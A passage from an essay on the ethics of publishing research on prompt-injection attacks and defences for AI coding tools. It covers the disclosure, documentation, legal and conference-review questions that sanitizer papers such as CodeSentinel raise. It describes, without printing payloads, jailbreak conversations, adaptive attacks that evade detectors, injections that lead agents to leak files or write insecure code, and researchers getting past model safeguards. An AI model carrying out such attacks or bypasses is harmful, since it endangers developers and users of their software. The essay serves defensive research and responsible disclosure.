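Catching more attacks would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. If the detector performed on code as Prompt Guard 2 did on Meta's test set, it would catch nearly all ten malicious elements but still raise about 10,000 false alarms. If it caught eight of the ten, it could wrongly flag only about eight harmless elements in a million for half its alarms to be real.

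The two missed elements create a different danger, because people may assume that anything the tool has passed is safe. Suppose developers' own review used to catch a share v of planted text, and they stop reviewing when they install a tool that catches a share r. The tool makes them safer only if:

r > v

If review caught five of ten attacks and the tool that replaces it catches eight, the number that get through falls from five to two. But if an attacker adapts to the tool and it catches only three, seven get through, and the developers would have been better off without it.

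Authors have a duty not to encourage more trust than their tests justify, in the tool's messages as much as in the paper. After a clean scan, the tool can accurately report "No known attack patterns found", but a green tick labelled "safe" encourages developers to skip their review. The tool should also report anything it has not scanned. Prompt Guard 2, for example, reads at most 512 tokens at a time, so developers have to split longer files and scan every piece.

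### What the documentation must state

Many developers will install a sanitizer without reading the paper, so its documentation needs to include the facts that limit the paper's claims.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Tested attacks | The categories, whether the attacks were static or adaptive, and which programming languages and models the tests covered |
| Known failures | The categories that get through, including any that the tool was never meant to stop |
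| Cost to clean code | The false alarm rate per element on ordinary projects, the effect on completed tasks, and the delay |
| Version | The version that produced each result, and what changed since the last one |
| Update channel | Where users learn of new versions, how urgent each one is, and when support will end |
| Contact | A private address for reports, how soon someone will reply, and what happens to reports the team won't act on |

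The harm a defence does to clean code is the easiest item to obscure, and CodeSentinel's F1 score obscures it. Yu and colleagues divide the attack success rate by the share of tasks the agent completes under attack, which gives the number of successful attacks per 100 completed tasks. This summary is convenient, but it gives the same score to a defence with 0.9% attack success and 90% of tasks completed as to one with 0.5% and 50%. Few developers would consider those two equally good, so the documentation should give both rates.

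Updates matter more for open tools than for hosted ones, because the authors can't change copies that people have already downloaded. Meta tells developers in *Llama Prompt Guard 2* to move to the new version, but a product will keep the old weakness if its maker misses that notice. A sanitizer could check for new versions and warn users when theirs is out of date. A team that expects to stop maintaining the tool when funding ends should give that date in the documentation.

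A list of known failures tells attackers where to start, but it can give only categories, such as "often misses misleading names in short functions". Attackers with a copy of the tool would soon discover these weaknesses anyway, while most users would never test for them.

### Whether tools for attacking defences should be public

Users also need a way to test a sanitizer on their own code and settings, and the obvious way is to attack it. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (*AVISE*, 2026) released an open-source framework that automates attacks on AI systems. They argue that if researchers stopped publishing such tools, security would stagnate and only malicious people would have sophisticated ones.

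Their results support part of this argument. They tried 25 scripted jailbreak conversations on each of nine open-weight models. By their own manual check, 19 of the 225 attempts worked when the program sent the scripts as written. When a small language model adapted each message to the target's replies, 108 worked. A developer with only the fixed scripts would have seriously underestimated the danger.

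Lempinen and colleagues don't show that security would stagnate without public tools. But Kurakin and colleagues found that almost no published adaptive attackers can be rerun on new models, which suggests that defenders already lack good public tools. To address misuse, the AVISE team says users should follow coordinated disclosure when they find a flaw, but this does nothing about dishonest users.

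Developers can meet much of the need for testing by releasing their sanitizer with a program that runs old, public attacks with harmless goals and lets users add their own. Whether to include a strong adaptive attacker is a separate decision that depends on how much it would help people who could not build one. The release should also include a harmless input that always gets flagged, so that users can check that the sanitizer is on. Antivirus companies have long used the standard EICAR test file for this purpose.

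A test program can also create false confidence or false alarms. In the run with fixed scripts, the AVISE framework's automated judge flagged 60 attacks as successful, but only 16 were. A test program's documentation therefore needs to include error rates, as a sanitizer's does.

### Laws on supplying dual-use tools

Releasing a sanitizer alone is unlikely to cause legal trouble, but adding an attack program can. In the UK, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make or supply an "article", which includes a program or data, intending that someone will use it to commit a computer misuse offence. Supplying one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way is also an offence. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

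The second offence is the greater worry for researchers, because it requires no bad intention and section 3A contains no explicit exemption for research. The risk is reduced by guidance in England and Wales under which prosecutors consider whether the maker developed the tool solely to commit offences and how widely people use it for legitimate purposes. An author who knows that misuse is possible does not necessarily believe it is likely. Clear instructions for authorized testing, harmless default goals and a record of why the team expected mostly legitimate use would help show that the team did not believe misuse was likely.

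The Act applies less clearly to code-context injection. Making an agent leak private files would probably count as unauthorized access. Getting an assistant to write an insecure function is harder to classify, at least until someone exploits it.

Other laws protect testers more clearly. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which many countries have joined, directs its members not to criminalize making or sharing tools for authorized testing. Section 202c of Germany's criminal code covers programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer crimes, and in 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a program is not covered merely because it could be used for crime.

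A foundation that supports an open-source sanitizer intended for commercial use may have duties as an "open-source steward" under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. According to The Next Web, stewards must keep a cybersecurity policy, report actively exploited vulnerabilities and cooperate with the authorities, but are exempt from penalties. Before the first vulnerability report arrives, a team that hands its sanitizer to a foundation should agree with it on who will answer reports.

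## Writing the ethics statement and reviewing it

Many security conferences now ask authors to explain in writing how they handled these decisions. The 2026 USENIX Security Symposium (USENIX Security '26) had some of the most detailed rules. Its organizers have relaxed one of them for 2027 but still refer authors to the 2026 guidelines.

### What USENIX Security '26 required

USENIX required every paper to include an appendix of up to one page called "Ethical Considerations". By default, authors had to carry out a stakeholder analysis, working out whom the research could affect and how. Stakeholders include companies, society and the research team.

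Authors had to consider the effects of doing the research separately from those of publishing it, because the two can affect different people. Testing an attack on a hosted coding tool mainly affects the provider, which pays for the computing, and perhaps its other customers. Publishing the attack affects everyone whose tool isn't protected against it.

USENIX counted violations of people's rights as harms even if nobody lost anything tangible. A team that tested its sanitizer on private code without permission would violate the developers' privacy even if the code never leaked. Authors had to state what they had done to reduce each harm and which harms remained. The remaining harms are the hardest to write about because listing them feels like arguing against one's own paper, but users need to know about them most.

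The appendix also had to justify the research and its publication separately. A search for payloads on the team's own computers may endanger nobody until the results are published, and the guidelines say that withholding finished work is sometimes the most ethical choice. They also tell authors not to decide first and then look for a supporting argument. Approval from an institutional review board, the committee that checks a university's research on people, was not enough, because USENIX does not expect such boards to understand security research well.

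Authors who found a vulnerability had to report it immediately unless they could show that a delay was better for users. The paper had to say whom they had told and what happened.

### The open-science rule and its exception

In a second required appendix, "Open Science", authors had to list the artifacts that reviewers needed to evaluate the paper and explain how to get them. They had to provide the artifacts when they submitted the paper. USENIX allowed exceptions for several reasons, such as keeping attackers from using adversarial methods "before defenses are deployed".

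The two appendices conflict when reducing harm means keeping working payloads private, because the open-science rule requires authors to justify withholding them. Under USENIX's call for artifacts, if reviewers don't accept the justification, the authors must share the material or lose the paper.

Code-context injection may never have a complete defence, so an author could use this exception to justify permanent secrecy. A good justification therefore names a particular defence and a date. Reviewers can assess a statement such as "The tool's maker will add a confirmation step by March 1, and we will release the payloads that day", whereas "These payloads are dangerous" is too vague.

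Authors should also give a separate argument for publishing or restricting each artifact. USENIX recommended putting sensitive material in a restricted deposit on an archive such as Zenodo and everything else in a public one. Authors who restricted harmless artifacts could lose their place at the conference. In a paper on a sanitizer, the case for restriction is strongest for new payloads that still work on products people use. There is almost no case for withholding payloads that anyone can download from an earlier paper.

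Authors could reasonably ask for a short delay in publishing new attacks on their own unreleased sanitizer while they strengthen it, but they should describe its weaknesses from the start so that developers can decide whether to adopt it.

The rules for USENIX Security '27 reduce the conflict by giving reviewers more access than the public. USENIX now asks authors to share all artifacts with reviewers if at all possible, and to mark any they will not make public because of "adversarial risk" or another good reason. Reviewers can then check results that depend on private payloads.

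This works only if the submission system is secure. *Security notice 202601* (Kohler, 2026) reports that an attacker broke into HotCRP, a website that conferences use to manage submissions, and downloaded the files of about 500 papers submitted to ACM CCS, another leading security conference. If a stolen paper linked to private payloads with no separate password, the attacker could have opened those too. For especially dangerous material, authors can give reviewers a smaller or redacted set. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* encourages this when full sharing isn't possible.

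The paper itself should also omit payloads. Both conferences let their chairs reject submissions that try to disrupt reviewing with prompt injections. A payload printed as an example could look like such an attempt or affect a reviewer's AI assistant.

### Rules at other conferences

In its 2026 call for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy required an ethics section in every paper but let authors with nothing to report write "None". For 2027, it has moved the statement to a registration form, and authors add it to the paper after acceptance. They may still write "None", but are encouraged to explain why. Anyone who presents a new tool or attack should also discuss in detail how people could use it for harm. This applies to papers on defences too, since a sanitizer is a new tool.

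At NDSS, a conference on network and system security, the ethics section is optional. But authors must still address the harm that their research or its publication could cause, and reviewers can reject a paper that doesn't.

| Conference | Ethics statement | Artifacts | Reporting vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security '26 | Required | Required at submission, or reasons for omitting them | Immediately, unless authors justify a delay |
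| USENIX Security '27 | Strongly encouraged | Required within three days of the paper deadline, or reasons | Refers authors to the 2026 guidelines |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Required at registration and in the final paper | Strongly encouraged | By the deadline for replying to reviewers, with rare exceptions |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Required if the work raises concerns | Required within three days of submission, or reasons | Follows USENIX Security '26 |
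| NDSS 2027 | Optional | Strongly encouraged after acceptance | Report a potentially high-impact flaw, or discuss the plan |

The ASIACCS 2027 *Call for Papers*, like ACM CCS's, requires an open-science appendix for every paper and an ethics appendix only for papers that may raise concerns.

Researchers also publish work on injection at machine-learning and language-processing conferences, which rely more on checklists. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, rejects papers that leave out its checklist. Its code of ethics says that models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. Ethics reviewers examine papers that other reviewers flag. According to NeurIPS (2026), the flag stays private, but if a paper is accepted, its authors may publish the ethics review. Researchers who present a defence should consider publishing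 the review, since it would show readers what an outsider thought of their decisions.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs many of the main conferences on language processing. Its review service, ACL Rolling Review, requires a checklist and a discussion of the work's limitations and possible effects on society. ACL also advises authors to consider misuse and dual use from the start of a project.

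The completed checklist now appears with each accepted paper, and misleading answers can lead to rejection without review (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*, 2025). But authors can truthfully answer "yes" to a question about risks even if their paper discusses them poorly.

ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* tell reviewers that a dataset on a sensitive topic doesn't need a full ethics review just because it might have a dual use. This is sensible, because otherwise nearly every security paper would need one.

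### The Menlo Report and the trolley problems

USENIX suggests that authors start from the four principles of the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026) traces the report to a dispute among network researchers over whether they could infiltrate botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have hijacked. The principles apply equally to publishing an attack.

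| Principle | Meaning | Question about publishing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for Persons | Let people make informed choices about risks to themselves | Can users of the vulnerable tool learn of the danger and avoid it? |
| Beneficence | Increase benefits and reduce harms | Will this level of detail prevent more attacks than it causes? |
| Justice | Share benefits and burdens fairly | Do small projects bear the risk while only large vendors get the payloads early? |
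| Respect for Law and Public Interest | Obey the law and be open and accountable | Is the release legal where each author works, and can outsiders check the claims? |

These principles can conflict, so USENIX also recommends a 2023 paper by Kohno and colleagues, *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*. A trolley problem is a thought experiment in which every available choice has a moral cost. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) retells one about a flaw in a medical device implanted in many patients. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can fix it. Consequence-based reasoning can favour silence, because the news would distress patients without making them safer. Rights-based reasoning can favour disclosure, because patients are entitled to know about their own bodies and decide what to do.

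The two approaches can also lead to different conclusions about releasing a set of payloads. In the earlier invented example, releasing 500 payloads would cause one extra successful attack and prevent three. The release is worthwhile if judged by its consequences. But suppose the extra victim will probably be someone who runs an old open-weight model at home and won't get the improved detectors. A rights-based critic could object that the release puts this person at risk without their consent to protect other people.

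The authors might satisfy both sides by publicly describing the attack and the settings that limit it, and sending the payloads only to people who build detectors. The home user would get a warning, and vendors could still improve their products. If there are too many detector developers to reach privately, this fails and the authors have to choose. For ordinary web vulnerabilities, preventing more attacks is probably the better reason. The objection is much stronger if the likely victims can't protect themselves even after a warning.

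USENIX asks authors in this position to explain which argument they followed and why, and to state their assumptions, such as how likely each outcome is. Without that explanation, authors could use whichever theory supports what they already wanted to do.

### What authors write in practice

Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, examined 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that present AI agents for breaking into computer systems. They scored what each paper reported, using categories based on the Menlo Report and the 2026 conference rules. They found that 57% of the papers acknowledged that their work had a dual use, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure. A countermeasure could be reporting a flaw or a bypass, restricting access to the agent for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to language models. Precautions that protected the experiment, such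 as a sandbox, appeared in 91% of the papers.

Only four papers (7%) said they had limited release for security reasons. Nine described getting around a model's safeguards, and none mentioned telling the provider. Happe and Cito treat these omissions as gaps in reporting, since some authors may have taken these steps without reporting them.

Concrete countermeasures appeared in 15% of papers that released code or attack prompts and in 15% of those that released neither. When general advice, such as keeping systems well secured, is also counted, the figures are 41% and 26%. That difference seems to favour openness, but it is only 11 papers against seven, with 27 in each group. If release made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 39% of the time by Fisher's exact test.

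The comparison also can't show whether authors who withhold material on principle help defenders less, because only four of the second group's 27 papers deliberately limited access to the agent. Limiting access was the only concrete countermeasure in the group. The other 23 papers didn't mention whether the agent was available.

Most of these numbers don't carry over to papers on defences. A sanitizer is itself a countermeasure, so almost any paper that presents one would score well on helping defenders. The finding about bypasses is more relevant. Researchers who test a defence often get past a model's safeguards or another team's detector, and they may also see this as a routine step not worth reporting.

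The audit by Lent and colleagues covered 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language-processing models, including papers on defences. Forty-one didn't discuss ethics, and none stated that its authors had used coordinated disclosure. Many tested old models or ones the researchers had trained themselves, so some teams may have had little to disclose. But the papers that tested newer commercial models didn't mention disclosure either.

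Lent and colleagues found that papers on defences more often claimed that their research was risk-free. Some authors wrote that misuse of their defence was unlikely or impossible. Another paper noted that attackers could study its defence to get around it. The study's keyword search covered only ACL's collection of papers, so the findings may not hold for security conferences.

Stricter rules may not improve these statements. Hantke and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers and interviewed 20 researchers, including current or former chairs of programme and ethics committees. They report that when USENIX first made ethics sections mandatory, for its 2025 conference, more than 20% of papers in the first round were rejected, mainly because the section was missing. Several interviewees warned that too many rules would encourage empty compliance, such as asking a language model to write the section.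 Happe and Cito also doubt that the rules will help much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a danger without reducing it.

USENIX's decision to make the appendix optional for 2027 may lead to fewer empty statements. But optional and conditional rules depend on authors noticing that their work carries a risk, and authors who propose defences seem especially likely to miss it. For these papers, a short required statement would be better, with a few specific questions that are hard to answer in general terms.

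### A fuller statement for CodeSentinel

The three-sentence ethics statement in the CodeSentinel paper is a good test case. This section compares it with USENIX's rules, but those rules apply only to papers submitted to its conference, so falling short of them is not misconduct.

The statement promises to describe attacks in high-level categories, which counts as a mitigation. Its clearest gap is in covering the remaining harms, since it doesn't mention the appendix that explains how to get past CodeSentinel. At three sentences, it has little room to consider everyone the work affects or to give separate reasons for doing the work and for publishing it. Under the open-science rule, Cheng and colleagues would also have had to share their code and data or explain why not.

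The following draft fills these gaps. Cheng and colleagues did not write it, and **everything in italics is invented**.

> Our work may affect developers who use AI coding tools, the people who rely on their software, the providers of the commercial models we tested, the developers of rival defences, and anyone who later uses CodeSentinel.
>
> We tested six published attacks. *We used public code and our own paid accounts, and limited each model to 2,000 queries to reduce the load on its provider.* We decided to do the experiments because the attacks were already public, *the tests put nobody else's code at risk*, and developers need better defences.
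>
> We describe the six attacks by category. An appendix gives the steps of three new attacks on CodeSentinel so that readers can judge how hard we tried to break it. We left out the payloads, but a skilled programmer could still rebuild these attacks and use them against CodeSentinel or a similar tool.
>
> CodeSentinel also misses some attacks, so developers who trust it too much may review code less carefully. It can remove harmless comments and names that a model needs. *The tool's instructions warn users about both problems.*
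>
> In one test, attacks tuned against another defence, DePA, cut its detection score by more than half. *We sent them to DePA's developers on April 2, and they replied that they already knew of the weakness. We found no new attack on a commercial product.*
>
> We decided separately to publish. *Nobody uses CodeSentinel yet*, so describing its weaknesses puts no current users at risk and may help others build something stronger. People who are considering using it also have a right to know how it fails. Both arguments support publishing the appendix.
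>
> *We are releasing the detector, the clean samples and the score for each node. Reviewers can also see the payloads for the three new attacks. We will publish these on December 1, after releasing a version of CodeSentinel that we have tested against them.*

The draft fits easily within USENIX's one-page limit. Authors who want more guidance can consult *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), which includes helping malicious actors in its list of harms that security research can cause.

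### Questions for reviewers

A reviewer can test a statement like this by comparing it with the rest of the paper.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Whom could the experiments harm, and whom could publication harm? | The statement lists only people who benefit |
| Which harms remain? | The authors say that nobody could misuse a defence |
| Does the statement match the appendices, figures and code? | It promises categories, but an appendix gives steps |
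| Who received a report of each new flaw, when, and how did they reply? | The authors say they disclosed responsibly but give no names or dates |
| Did the authors report ways around other defences or a model's safeguards? | The paper treats a bypass as an ordinary part of the method |
| Why is each artifact private, and until when? | One reason covers everything, with no end date |
| Can reviewers check results that depend on private artifacts? | Nobody outside the team has seen the payloads behind the main result |
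| Why did the authors decide to publish? | They give only their reasons for doing the research |

Reviewers should ask for a more detailed ethics statement when the risk is greater. A team that tested a sanitizer on old public attacks may need only a paragraph, while a team with a new attack on a popular coding agent should answer every question in detail. If a team has a good reason to keep payloads from reviewers, the reviewers can ask it to limit its claim to what the available evidence supports.

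ACM CCS forbids reviewers from uploading any part of a submission to a public AI service. This rule matters even more for a paper on injection, because the upload could reveal an unpublished attack and the attack could also affect the AI's answer.

In another of Kohno's trolley problems, as Lent and colleagues retell it, a reviewer reads an anonymous submission that describes a severe flaw in their own employer's product. Telling the employer could protect many users but would break the confidentiality promised to the authors. The reviewer can ask the conference chairs to contact the authors and urge them to report the flaw immediately. Authors can prevent the problem by reporting the flaw before submitting the paper.
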